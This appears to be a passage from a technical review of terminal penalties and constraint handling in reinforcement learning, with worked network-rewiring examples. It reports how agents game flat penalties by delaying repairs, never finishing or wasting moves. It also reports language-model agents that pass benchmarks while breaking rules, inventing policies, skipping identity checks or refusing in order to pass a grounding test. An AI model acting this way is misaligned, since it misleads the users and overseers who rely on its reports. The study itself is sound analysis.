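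Each rare failure also has a large but temporary effect on the value estimate. An action that returns 2 in 99% of cases and −10 otherwise has a true average of 1.88. With a step size of 0.1, one failure lowers an estimate of 2 to 0.8, and twenty successes then raise it to 1.85. The estimate is much too low just after a failure and slightly too high most of the time.

### Flat and graded penalties: the data-harvesting experiment

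*Multi-agent Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared different terminal penalties. In the simulation, a team of flying agents has to collect all the data from a set of ground sensors and finish at assigned locations as quickly as possible. Each step subtracts 1 from the reward, so the agents have a reason to finish early even without a terminal penalty.

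They trained agents with three reward schemes, using the same policy-gradient algorithm, PPO, for each. The first scheme gave a large penalty to every unsuccessful episode. The second, which they call a Lagrangian penalty, maximised

$$\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}\gamma^n r(x_n) - \lambda^{\top} f(x_N, g)$$

where $x_N$ is the final state and $g$ is the goal. The function $f$ has two parts: the time the last agent would still need to reach its destination at full speed, and the amount of data left at the sensors. The third scheme had no penalty. They ran each scheme with ten random seeds and three sets of training settings, 30 runs in all.

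| Terminal penalty | Steps to finish |
| --- | --- |
| Large | 105.8 ± 33.8 |
| Lagrangian | 18.1 ± 0.8 |
| None | 27.8 ± 0.7 |

Training without a penalty converged fastest, but the Lagrangian penalty gave the best final result. The large penalty did far worse than no penalty.

Both penalties come once, at the end of the episode, so the experiment doesn't compare late feedback with step-by-step feedback. The main difference is that the Lagrangian penalty grows with the amount of data the agent leaves behind, so the agent can learn from failures before it has ever succeeded.

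The size of the penalty may also have contributed, since a larger penalty makes returns more variable. Wu and colleagues don't say how big their large penalty was, and they didn't test a smaller flat penalty.

The 105.8 figure needs careful reading because the paper counts each failed run as the maximum number of steps allowed but doesn't state that maximum. If ±33.8 is a standard deviation and every run either finished in about 18 steps or timed out, the figures would fit a limit of about 120 steps and a failure rate of 87%. The result would then mostly reflect failure to complete the task rather than slow completion.

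The result may not fully apply to the rewiring task, where random behaviour on small networks often passes the check. But grading the penalty there would be easy, because a search that tests connectivity can also count the pieces. The designer could subtract 10 for a network in two pieces and 2 more for each extra piece. This would not weaken the deterrent, because even the mildest failure would still receive the full −10.

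### Starting the penalty before the end

Another way to give the agent more feedback is to apply the final test during the last part of the episode as well. Bloor, Del Rio Chanona and Tsay (2025), in *Hierarchical RL-MPC for Demand Response Scheduling*, did this for a simulated plant that separates nitrogen from air. The agent shifts production towards hours when electricity is cheap, but the storage tank must be back at its middle level after 24 hours. For a constraint $h(x_T) \le 0$ on the final state, the reward includes

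$$\begin{cases} -\lambda\, h(x_t)^2 & \text{if } h(x_t) > 0 \text{ and } t > t_a \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $t_a$ is the time at which the penalty begins. Two penalties of this form, one for each direction, can hold the tank at an exact level.

Neither of the two controllers that Bloor and colleagues tested met the storage requirement. An agent that controlled the plant directly missed by much more than one that set production targets for a conventional controller. They attribute the larger miss mainly to cautious production in the first hours, which left too little nitrogen in storage. When a penalty begins late, the learner still has to connect it with decisions made in those early hours. Training was also short, at 10,000 steps or about 104 simulated days, and they didn't test one penalty at the end of the episode for comparison.

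Starting the penalty earlier also changes the requirement. If the penalty in the rewiring task began after decision 9, the agent would receive a penalty for a split that it was about to repair with its last rewiring. A late start leaves the agent mostly free to pass through disconnected networks, but gives it less warning.

### Potential-based shaping

Reward shaping adds extra rewards to guide learning, but careless additions can change which behaviour is best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of slides, cites an experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise riding away from it. The agent learned to ride in circles. A bonus for reconnecting a network would have the same flaw, since the agent could collect it repeatedly by splitting the network and repairing it.

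Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. They proved that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and that no other form guarantees this in every environment.

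The proof uses the fact that shaping changes the optimal value $Q(s,a)$ to $Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. This subtracts the same amount from the value of every action in a state, so the ranking of the actions stays the same.

For an episode that stops after $N$ steps, the shaping rewards mostly cancel. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes the shaped return as

$$U_\Phi = U + \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

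where $U$ is the original return. The agent can't influence $\Phi(s_0)$, but it can influence which state it ends in. The potential of the final state must therefore be zero. In Grześ's example, one ending pays 100 and another pays nothing, but their potentials are 10 and 1,000. With $\gamma$ close to 1, the shaped rewards are about 110 and 1,000, so the agent prefers the worse ending.

The zero-potential condition applies to any state in which an episode stops, including when time runs out. In the rewiring task, any network can be the last, so the designer has to set the potential to zero at the last step for every network. The same network can keep its usual potential at earlier steps.

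The two episodes below show how shaping affects the terminal penalty. The potential $\Phi$ is −10 while the network is split and 0 otherwise, except that it is always 0 in the final state. In the first episode, the agent splits the network at decision 3 and never repairs it. In the second, it repairs the split at decision 8 and ends with an entropy reward of 2.

| Episode | Reward at decision 3 | Reward at decision 8 | Reward at decision 12 | Total |
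| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Split, never repaired | −10 | 0 | −10 + 10 = 0 | −10 |
| Split, then repaired | −10 | +10 | 2 | 2 |

Shaping applies the penalty at the decision that split the network and cancels it if the agent repairs the damage. Each episode's total is the same as without shaping. If the designer forgot to reset the potential at the end of the episode, the first episode's total penalty would be 20.

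Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proved that a Q-learner with this kind of shaping makes the same updates as it would without shaping if it started with the potentials as its Q-value estimates. Here, every action in a disconnected network would start at −10 instead of 0, so the untried fifth removal would no longer make a doomed state look harmless.

A potential of −10 is too low when the agent can still repair the split, and may discourage it from exploring useful plans. It would be better to use −10 only when the network has too many pieces for the remaining rewirings to reconnect. Either version requires connectivity checks during training but not afterward, and these checks are fast for networks. In routing with time windows, telling whether a route can still succeed is NP-hard, so the designer could use a rough guess as the potential. A wrong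 guess could slow learning but wouldn't change the optimal policy, whereas a mask based on the same guess might block the best route.

An agent may fail to find the optimal policy even when reward shaping preserves it. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) argues that potential-based methods are effectively unsuitable for adding exploration bonuses in long, complex episodes. These methods require the discounted total of the bonuses to be independent of the agent's actions. The paper proposes a way to drop that requirement without changing the optimal policies, and tests it on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game with very sparse rewards.

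### Redistributing the return

With shaping, the designer has to choose a potential. *RUDDER* (2018) instead trains a neural network to predict an episode's return from its sequence of states and actions. Each decision's reward is then the change it causes in the prediction. In the twelve-step example, suppose the prediction is −0.4 until decision 3 and −10 afterwards. Decision 3 receives −9.6, the start of the episode receives the remaining −0.4, and decision 12 no longer receives a penalty.

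In one set of artificial tasks, *RUDDER*'s learning time barely changed as the delay grew. The table gives learning times relative to *RUDDER*'s at a delay of 10 steps. Monte Carlo learning uses the full return of each episode, as REINFORCE does.

| Delay | *RUDDER* | Monte Carlo | Q-learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 steps | 1.0 | 3.1 | 18.8 |
| 20 steps | 1.1 | 6.5 | 48.7 |
| 35 steps | 1.1 | 14.3 | 108.9 |

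*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several later alternatives. One method learns a reward for each decision so that their sum is as close as possible to the return. Another fits the return using only a random part of each episode, which takes less computation but is less accurate. The simplest divides the return equally, so each of the twelve decisions would receive −0.83. Equal division shortens the delay, but a single episode still doesn't show which decision was at fault.

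A return predictor needs examples of both outcomes. If every episode so far has failed, it can predict −10 from the start, and no decision will change the prediction.

### Learning blame from accept-or-reject labels

Low, Gong and Kumar (2026), in *TraCeS*, apply a similar idea to constraints. Their method doesn't need a formula for the constraint, only labels that accept or reject an episode, or part of one. A neural network reads the episode and gives each step a factor $p_t$ between 0 and 1. The predicted probability that the episode is acceptable is the product of these factors:

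$$\hat P(\text{accept}) = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p_t$$

Training adjusts the factors until the products match the labels. A step that often appears in rejected episodes but rarely in accepted ones should get a low factor. A step with factor $p_t$ then has a cost of $-\ln p_t$, and an ordinary Lagrangian method limits the average total cost per episode.

In the twelve-step example, the predicted probability might be 0.95 before decision 3 and 0.05 afterwards. Decision 3 would have a factor of 0.053 and a cost of 2.9, while the later decisions would have costs near zero. Low and colleagues aim for an acceptance rate of 90%, so they limit the average total cost to $-\ln 0.9$, or about 0.11.

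No factor can exceed 1, so the predicted probability cannot rise during an episode. This reflects the assumption that violations are irreversible. The assumption fails for a rewiring agent if "violation" means that the network is disconnected, because the agent can reconnect it. It holds if "violation" means that the network is past repair, and a final check labels that condition correctly. Labels partway through the episode would have to use the same definition.

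In the main experiments, a simulator labelled selected episodes every 5 or 20 steps, according to whether a hidden cost had gone over 25. The average cost stayed below 25 on all twelve robot tasks. On four of the tasks, Low and colleagues also tried a single label at the end of each episode, which is the closest match to a final check.

| Task | Average cost, labels during the episode | Average cost, one label at the end | Reward, labels during the episode | Reward, one label at the end |
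| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | 19.5 | 16.6 | 2,885 | 2,519 |
| HalfCheetah | 22.4 | 50.8 | 2,373 | 1,530 |
| AntRun | 21.4 | 26.6 | 591 | 518 |
| CarRun | 23.3 | 6.2 | 568 | 511 |

With one label per episode, the average cost exceeded the limit of 25 on two tasks, and the reward was lower on all four. Results on HalfCheetah varied greatly between seeds, with a standard deviation of 51.6. The comparison isn't exact because training with one label used 5,000 labelled episodes per task, while training with several used between about 2,700 and 8,800. An average cost below 25 also doesn't show the violation rate.

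In a smaller test with only three seeds, a person watched 100 episodes per seed and marked those in which the HalfCheetah robot fell over within 150 steps. After training on these labels, the robot stayed upright in 67% of evaluation episodes, compared with 50% and 33% for two other methods.

The method is most useful when the designer can get only a judgment of the whole episode. If the constraint is that a network must stay connected, a program can find the removal that split it, so there is little reason to learn from labels which removal was at fault.

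### Training for feasibility first

Schmid and colleagues dealt with their late reward by changing the order of training. Their simulated robot had 15 steps to reach a target without entering forbidden areas, and had to succeed with a probability of at least 0.6 while using as little movement as possible. They trained it in three stages:

1. They gave success a very large weight and started the robot from random positions.
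2. They kept the large weight but always started the robot from its real starting position.
3. They adjusted the weight until the robot succeeded about 60% of the time, which let it take more risk to save movement.

Random starting positions help because some are close to the target, where even an untrained robot will sometimes succeed. The robot can then build on those successes when it starts further away. Training for the rewiring task could similarly begin with episodes of a single rewiring and no entropy reward.

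The robot still tended to take cautious routes. On a map with a narrow gap in the forbidden area, it went around the area instead of through the gap. Its successful trips had an average cost of 16.3, compared with 14.3 for a policy that Schmid and colleagues calculated by dynamic programming. The robot's successful trips also had a higher cost than those of the calculated policy on two of the other three maps. Schmid and colleagues suggest that the order of training may be responsible, since the robot approaches the final trade-off from the safest policy.

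A rewiring agent could get stuck in a similar way. Rewiring a machine that has only one link never splits a tree, so an agent trained first on connectivity might learn to choose only those machines. It would pass every check, but once the entropy reward was added, it might rarely try other rewirings, some of which could raise entropy more.

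## Behaviours the penalty encourages and fails to prevent

A flat terminal penalty doesn't depend on how long the network was disconnected, how badly it failed the final check or how narrowly it passed, so it gives the agent no reason to shorten an outage, limit the damage or leave a safety margin. The agent will do the opposite if that earns slightly more reward.

### Delaying a repair

In the rewiring study, the agent receives all its reward at the end of the episode, so it gains nothing from a long outage. It could gain from one if it earned rewards during the episode.

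Suppose the agent in the four-machine network has ten moves, and the operator pays rent on every link after each move. Suppose also that the agent can change only two links, C–D, which costs 5 each time rent is paid, and A–D, which costs 1. All three plans below pass the final check.

| Plan | Periods with D cut off | Total rent saved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add A–D, then delete C–D | 0 | 35 |
| Delete C–D, then add A–D straight away | 1 | 41 |
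| Delete C–D, then add A–D with the last move | 9 | 49 |

Each extra period of outage saves 1 more, so the agent leaves D disconnected until its last move. A larger terminal penalty makes no difference because none of these plans incurs it.

The penalty matters only if the repair might fail. If each attempt to add a link failed 5% of the time, repairing one period earlier would leave room for a second attempt and cut the risk of failure from 5% to 0.25%. Repairing earlier would also give up a saving of about 1, so it would be worthwhile only if the penalty were above 21, and with a penalty of 10 the agent would still wait.

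### Offsetting

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, who study penalties for unwanted side effects, call it *offsetting* when an agent cancels out an earlier effect of its own actions to reduce a penalty. Repairing a split network is useful offsetting, but offsetting becomes a problem when the agent reverses something it was supposed to achieve.

Suppose an agent earns 3 for isolating an infected machine and loses 10 if the network is disconnected at the end. It can isolate the machine to earn the 3, then reconnect it just before the final check. The episode passes the check with a return of 3, but the infected machine is back on the network.

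A side-effect penalty compares the state of the world with a baseline, and the choice of baseline affects whether offsetting pays. Three common choices are:

- the starting state
- the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted
- the state that would result if the agent did nothing at the present step, known as the stepwise baseline.

The network in the rewiring task starts out connected, so the final check works like a comparison with the starting state and gives the agent a reason to repair a split. A stepwise penalty, which compares each action with doing nothing, would penalize the agent for splitting the network. After that, doing nothing would leave the network split, so repairing it would not reduce the penalty and the agent might leave it split.

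It seems better to keep the final check and fix the harmful case by changing the task reward. The designer could reward the agent only if the infected machine is isolated in the final state, and test whether the other machines are connected.

### When breaking the constraint helps

Allowing temporary violations can also let the agent reach networks it otherwise couldn't. For example, with two rewirings, the agent can turn the row of six machines, A to F, into a new row, B–A–D–C–F–E, by replacing B–C with C–F and D–E with A–D.

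Whichever replacement the agent makes first splits the network, and the second reconnects it. The agent can't pair the links differently, because each new link shares a machine with only one of the links it could remove. If the agent had to keep the network connected throughout, it would need at least three rewirings. Both networks are single rows, so this change doesn't increase entropy, but it shows that the stricter rule can put some networks out of reach.

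Routing research provides evidence that letting a solver break constraints partway through an episode can improve results. *Learning to Search Feasible and Infeasible Regions of Routing Problems* (Ma, Cao and Chee, 2023) studies deliveries by vehicles with limited capacity. Its solver starts with a complete set of routes and repeatedly swaps links between stops to shorten the routes. Earlier solvers like it masked any swap that would overload a vehicle. Ma and colleagues argue that valid solutions often form disconnected groups, so a solver that can't pass through overloaded routes may miss the best ones.

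Two solvers were tested with and without the mask on 1,000 problems with 20 customers each. The table shows how much longer their routes were than those of the best solver in the comparison, averaged over four training runs.

| Solver, swapping two links at a time | With the mask | With overloads allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Upgraded version of an earlier solver | 0.13% | 0.08% |
| Ma and colleagues' solver | 0.27% | 0.05% |

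Both solvers also ran slightly faster without the mask. The improvements are small in absolute terms, but problems of this size left little room for improvement.

Besides removing the mask, Ma and colleagues gave the solver extra inputs that marked the overloaded parts of each route, which consistently improved training. They also added a small bonus for good solutions that were only slightly overloaded, and a small penalty for extreme search patterns. By their formula, the penalty is zero if between about 25% and 75% of invalid solutions lead to another invalid one, and it reaches its maximum below 5% or above 95%. A matching term applies to valid solutions, so the two terms encourage the solver to keep moving back and forth between valid and invalid solutions.

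The routing solver keeps the best solution found so far, so it can end its search on an overloaded route without losing a valid one. The rewiring agent lacks this safeguard and has to submit whatever network it has after its last rewiring. A designer could add the safeguard by testing connectivity after every rewiring and installing the connected network with the highest entropy. This would bring back the repeated checks that the end-of-episode penalty avoids, but they take little computation.

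*Towards Efficient Constraint Handling in Neural Solvers for Routing Problems* (2026) describes a solver with one part that builds routes and another that refines them. Because the two parts train together, the first learns to produce routes that the second can improve in about 10 steps, compared with 5,000 in earlier work.

These results concern routes that exist only in a computer until the search ends. Ma and colleagues distinguish routing from safe reinforcement learning, which aims to avoid risky actions altogether in an uncertain environment.

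### All failures cost the same

Doorman and colleagues' agent receives −10 whether it cuts off one machine or breaks the whole network apart, so it can prefer a plan that does more damage on average. Suppose one plan for the 461-node network has a 5% chance of isolating a single machine, and another has a 4% chance of splitting the network in half. If the plans are otherwise equal, the agent will choose the second because its expected penalty is 0.4 instead of 0.5, even though it cuts off about 9 machines on average, compared with 0.05 for the first.

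A flat penalty also gives the agent no reason to limit the damage once failure is certain. In the four-machine network, suppose an agent with four moves has used three to delete C–D, A–B and C–A, saving 9. Only B–C remains, so the network is in three pieces, and one move can't reconnect them all. The table compares three possible last moves. The graded penalty is 10 for a network in two pieces and 3 more for each extra piece.

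| Last move | Pieces at the end | Return if −10 replaces the reward | Return if the agent loses a flat 10 | Return with the graded penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add A–D | 2 | −10 | −2 | −2 |
| Do nothing | 3 | −10 | −1 | −4 |
| Delete B–C | 4 | −10 | 1 | −5 |

When −10 replaces the reward, as in the rewiring study, all three moves earn the agent the same. When the designer subtracts the penalty from the reward, the agent's best move is to delete the last link and isolate every machine. Only the graded penalty makes it reconnect as much as it can. The added penalty for each extra piece must exceed what the agent gains by creating it, which is 2 here.

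Counting pieces is a crude way to measure damage. For a network of 30 machines, the share of machines outside the largest piece gives a more sensible ranking:

| Final network | Pieces | Share cut off | Penalty of 10 + 10 × share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One isolated machine | 2 | 3% | 10.3 |
| Three isolated machines | 4 | 10% | 11.0 |
| Two equal halves | 2 | 50% | 15.0 |
| Every machine isolated | 30 | 97% | 19.7 |

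Without the fixed 10 in this formula, the penalty would be only 10 times the share, so isolating one machine would subtract 0.33 from the reward in a network of 30 and 0.02 in a network of 461. The average MERW reward on 30-node networks was about 2, so isolating a machine might often increase the agent's total reward.

Bi and colleagues used a similar combination for routes with time windows. The first term of their penalty is the total lateness, $\sum_i \max(t_i - u_i, 0)$, where $t_i$ is the arrival time at stop $i$ and $u_i$ is its deadline. The second is the number of late stops. Missing one deadline by 0.01 hours adds 0.01 to the first term and 1 to the second. They report that adding the count reduced the share of invalid routes.

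The amount of damage a failed plan would do matters directly when the agent acts on a live network, but not when the operator tests each plan before installing it and discards the failures. Even then, a graded penalty may help the agent learn, as the data-harvesting experiment suggested.

### Passing with no margin

A network can pass the final check even if the next broken cable would split it. The entropy reward can push the agent towards such networks.

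A ring of six machines has no bridges. With three rewirings, the agent can link one machine to all the others, leaving one link from the old ring between two of those others. The new network still has six links, but three of them are bridges. Its MERW entropy is 0.92, compared with 0.69 for the ring, so the agent earns about 2.3.

Suppose each link has an independent 1% chance of failing in a given month. The ring becomes disconnected only if at least two links fail, which has a probability of about 0.15%. The new network has a 3.0% chance of becoming disconnected, about twenty times higher.

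A graded penalty doesn't help, because both networks pass and incur no penalty. The designer could instead subtract a small amount for each bridge in the final network. In this example, the amount would have to exceed 0.76 to cancel the gain in entropy. If the network must survive the failure of any one link, the designer should make that the constraint and fail any network that contains a bridge.

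The number of bridges doesn't show how much each one matters. In a 30-machine star, a broken link isolates one machine, but in a row of 30 it cuts off an average of 7.8, counting the smaller side.

That difference matters for one baseline in the rewiring study, which changes links to lower the network's algebraic connectivity, a number that tends to be higher when a network is harder to split. On large trees, this baseline raised the intruder's cost far more than the trained agents did. Doorman and colleagues think it probably turned the trees into long strings. A string is hard for an intruder to explore and still passes the connectivity check, but it is slow for ordinary users and vulnerable to a single break in the middle.

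### The salesperson's target

Economists have found similar problems with workplace targets. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, describes a salesperson who earns a bonus for reaching a monthly target. Near the end of the month, if she is far below the target or has already reached it, another sale won't affect her bonus, so she may hold sales back to get a head start on the next month.

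A flat penalty creates similar incentives for the rewiring agent. Joining the pieces of a network split in two avoids the whole penalty, but if there are four pieces and one rewiring left, joining two of them avoids none of it. In a connected network, a backup link has no value to the agent unless it also raises entropy.

The salesperson can exploit the target because she can see her progress and adjust. In an older model by the economist James Mirrlees, a worker chooses his effort once, and output is effort plus normally distributed luck. The employer can get arbitrarily close to the ideal outcome by paying a fixed wage and severely punishing very low output, because output that low is overwhelming evidence of low effort. But Holmström notes that such a contract performs poorly if the worker learns something before choosing how hard to work.

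*Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1987) derives the best contract for a worker who acts repeatedly. In a simple version, the worker makes either one sale or none in each period, and chooses each period's effort after seeing all the earlier results. If the worker's aversion to risk doesn't depend on wealth, the best contract is a base salary plus the same bonus for every sale, however many the worker has already made. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute this result partly to the worker's ability to "undermine and exploit" more complicated contracts.

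The theorem doesn't apply directly to the rewiring agent, which has no hidden effort and no aversion to risk. But the reasoning suggests a simple graded penalty, such as 10 for every piece beyond the first, so that joining two pieces would always reduce the penalty by 10.

Extending the same idea to networks that pass would mean rewarding the agent for every backup link. That would encourage a margin, but the agent might add unnecessary links at the expense of entropy. A designer who knows how much margin is enough can require it in the final check instead.

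A graded penalty isn't always useful, though. Holmström gives the example of insurance against break-ins, where the owner's precautions can make a break-in less likely but don't affect how much the burglars take. The best contract charges the owner a fixed amount for any break-in, because the size of the loss gives no further information about the precautions. Similarly, if chance alone determined how many machines a split cut off, grading the penalty would add noise to the agent's returns without helping it learn. In the rewiring task, however, the agent's choices do determine the damage.

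### When the agent controls the ending

In Doorman and colleagues' setup, each episode has a fixed number of rewirings, so the agent can't choose when the final check happens. If it could, the penalty would affect that choice too.

Suppose the network is connected and the agent would earn a reward of 2 if it stopped now. One more rewiring would add 0.4, but the agent estimates some risk that it would split the network beyond repair. Under the break-even rule, a penalty of 10 makes the agent stop if that risk is above $0.4/12.4$, or 3.2%. A penalty of 1,000 makes it stop at any risk above 0.04%. Since the original network already passes the check, an agent facing such a large penalty may not rewire anything.

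Once the network is broken, the agent may instead avoid finishing. If the check happens only when the agent declares that it is done, and there is no time limit, the agent can avoid the −10 penalty by never finishing. Even if it has to finish eventually, discounting gives it an incentive to delay. With a discount factor of 0.99, waiting 100 steps shrinks the discounted penalty from 10 to about 3.7.

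The designer could add a per-step penalty, but it must be neither too small nor too large. At the same discount factor, a penalty of 0.1 per step forever is worth exactly −10, so any smaller penalty still makes waiting better than failing immediately. A large penalty can discourage repairs. If the penalty is 1 per step and a repair takes 15 steps, an agent with no discounting gets −10 by failing immediately and −13 by repairing the network, even with a reward of 2 for the repaired network. A fixed episode length, or a time limit with the same check at the end, avoids the incentive to wait.

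### Excessive caution

An agent that can't stop early can still avoid risk by wasting its moves. In the rewiring task, it could safely move a single-link machine to a new neighbour and back, for a return of 0.

The size of the penalty, $P$, determines when an agent prefers wasting moves to attempting a useful plan. On trees, the average MERW reward was 1.67. An agent that expects this reward from a useful plan will waste moves if it puts the plan's risk of failure above $1.67/(1.67+P)$. This threshold is 14% for a penalty of 10 but only 0.17% for a penalty of 1,000, so at the larger penalty, slightly overestimating the risk would be enough to make the agent waste moves.

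The violation rate wouldn't reveal the problem, but comparing the agent's task reward with that of an agent that does nothing would.

The next table shows the effects of replacing a flat terminal penalty with a graded one that still has a large fixed part.

| Behaviour | Does grading remove it? | A more direct remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delaying a repair | No, because the final network passes | Charge for each period of outage |
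| Further damage after certain failure | Yes, if the charge exceeds the agent's gain from the damage | None needed |
| Ignoring the size of a failure when taking risks | Mostly, though the fixed part still weighs all failures equally | A larger graded part |
| Passing with no margin | No, because the final network passes | Put the margin in the final check |
| Never finishing | No, because any penalty is worth avoiding | A time limit with the same check |
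| Stopping early or wasting moves | No, because the fixed part still deters risk | A smaller penalty, or better information about bridges |

### Language-model agents

Many developers now train or score language-model agents by their final result. These agents carry out tasks by calling software tools, such as an airline's booking system. Their instructions usually include rules about how to do the task, and checking only the final result may miss violations of them.

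Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured such violations on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and an online shop. The benchmark mainly tests whether the database ends in the correct state. Cao and colleagues ran three models four times on each task. They then used GPT-5 to judge whether the agent had:

- followed the company's policy
- described the policy correctly
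- reported data accurately
- done what it told the customer it had done
- respected the customer's wishes
- answered the customer's questions.

A run with a violation of any kind no longer counted as a success.

| Model | Domain | Passed the benchmark | Passed with no violation | Share of passes with a violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | Shop | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
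| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Shop | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Shop | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

The stricter count also changed the ranking. Mistral-Large-3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking on the shop tasks by the benchmark's own score, but did worse once violations counted. GPT-5 passed all four attempts on 58% of the shop tasks, but on only 24% without any violation.

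Cao and colleagues manually checked all 131 airline successes that the judge had flagged and confirmed about 94% to 95% for each model. The judge therefore raised few false alarms, but the check didn't measure how many violations the judge missed, and GPT-5 was also judging its own runs. Only about a quarter to a third of the violations in these cases were actions that broke the company's policy. Most of the others were false or misleading statements, such as an invented rule or a wrong refund amount. A database test can't detect a false statement, and the agent can't reliably undo its effect on the customer.

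In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) found a similar gap on τ²-bench, a later version of τ-bench that adds telecom tasks. Their tool uses GPT-5 mini to extract rules from an agent's instructions and then check each run against them. Of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with a perfect benchmark score, 48 (83%) broke at least one procedural rule.

Many of these violations were probably minor. Across all 140 runs by that model, 449 of the 723 violations were for writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which the instructions forbade. In one run, a customer asked the agent to cancel two duplicate bookings. The agent did so and received full marks, but the checking tool flagged it for remarking that the new itinerary "now makes more sense" and for not looking at the bookings again afterwards. That last requirement came from a plan the checking tool had predicted,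 not from an explicit airline rule.

Other violations were more serious. Another model, o4-mini, skipped a required identity check seven times before changing a customer's account. Counting both kinds of violation equally has the same weakness as a flat penalty. Sharma and colleagues recommend separating violations by severity, and Cao and colleagues suggest weighting them by the risk they create.

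Both studies tested models that newer ones have replaced, so current rates may differ. Neither trained an agent, so they show that final checks miss violations but don't show that training on final results causes violations.

A correct answer can also come from a method that won't work elsewhere. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) asked three models, which could list and read files, where to find particular functions and classes in 16 public software projects. Under an ordinary prompt, Qwen3.5-397B answered correctly in 49.7% of runs, but every one of those answers included at least one name, path or number that hadn't appeared in the files it had read. The model was probably relying on what it remembered from training. Across all the models, accuracy fell from 52% on the most popular projects to 24% on the least popular, though popularity may not be the only reason, since the projects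 also differed in size and complexity.

The automatic test for unsupported details was imperfect, and agreed with a language-model judge only slightly more than chance would predict. However, the judge was stricter, accepting 6.4% of answers as fully supported, compared with 20.9% for the test.

Elkoussy and Perez then told the models to answer only from what they had retrieved, or to refuse. For Gemma-4-31B, the share of runs that passed the test rose from 1.6% to 13.1%, but only 3.4% of runs both passed and gave a correct answer. Most of the extra passes were refusals, which satisfied the rule because they contained no details to check. A stricter prompt produced this result, not a penalty, but it resembles the behaviour of the rewiring agent that wastes its moves.

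In a separate experiment, Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model with a reward based half on how well it followed a procedure, measured as the weighted share of rules it obeyed. On 360 test tasks, the average procedure score rose from 0.56 to 0.78, and the share of correct answers from 13% to 57%. The other half of the reward came from correct answers and similarity to a reference run, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the procedure score. The model still got every answer wrong on the hardest kind of task, which combined nested loops with branching. They suggest breaking such procedures into smaller parts, so that the model can earn credit for completing some of them.

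## Checking at every step: masks, early termination and running costs

Suppose the agent in the four-machine network is about to delete C–D, which would cut D off. With only a final check, the agent isn't penalized until the episode ends. A designer who checks at every step can block the move, stop the agent's rewards once D is disconnected, or penalize every move that leaves D disconnected. Of these, only blocking the move can prevent violations during training.

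### Action masks

Before the agent chooses, a mask tests each available action, sets the probability of every forbidden one to zero and rescales the rest. If the policy gives action $a$ the score $\phi(a)$, the masked probability is

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{m(s,a)\,e^{\phi(a)}}{\sum_{a'} m(s,a')\,e^{\phi(a')}}$$

where $m(s,a)$ is 1 for a permitted action and 0 for a forbidden one. Suppose the agent must delete a link, and gives C–D a probability of 0.7 and each triangle link 0.1. A bridge search finds C–D, and after masking each triangle link has a probability of 1/3. If the test is correct, the network stays connected in every episode, including the first.

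However, the agent doesn't learn to avoid C–D. It never experiences the result of a masked action, so without the mask it might still choose C–D 70% of the time. Bi and colleagues tested this kind of dependence on routing problems with 50 customers and moderately tight time windows. With the look-ahead mask, 4.5% of their solver's routes were invalid, compared with 77% when they switched the mask off for testing. A solver trained with the same penalty but no look-ahead mask produced 15% invalid routes when tested without one. A designer who trains with a mask should therefore expect to keep running it after training.

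If checking every action takes too much computation, the agent may have to discover the mask by trial and error. Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026), in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, give the example of building design, where each action refines a plan and checking it may require extensive simulations. The usual alternative is to penalise invalid actions, which Reboul and colleagues call "fundamentally flawed" as a way to learn. Whether an action is allowed is a fixed fact, but a penalty mixes that fact with noisy rewards, so the agent may repeat an action it has already seen fail.

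In their model, an invalid action ends the episode, and each attempt reveals an exact score. The score is a weighted sum of $d$ known features and is positive for valid actions. Each attempt with a new combination of features therefore gives one equation for the weights, so an agent that remembers the results makes at most $d$ mistakes. The Q-learner described earlier, with a step size of 0.1, needed about 97 failures to move its estimate for one early mistake halfway to −10. This comparison overstates the advantage of remembering results, because connectivity isn't a weighted sum of simple features, but remembering failures exactly would still help in the rewiring task.

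Reboul and colleagues also show that the timing of an agent's experiments can affect how much reward a mistake forfeits. In one of their examples, the agent can test the same uncertain actions at the start of an episode, where a mistake forfeits all the reward, or at the end, where it forfeits only the last step's reward. A learner that always pursues the plan with the highest possible return keeps testing at the start.

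### Shields

A robot's motor command can take any value in a range, so a mask can't test the options one by one. Designers often use a *shield* instead, which lets the agent choose and then corrects an unsafe choice. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, study shields that substitute the closest safe action:

$$\Phi(s,a) = \arg\min_{\tilde a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \tilde a - a \rVert^2$$

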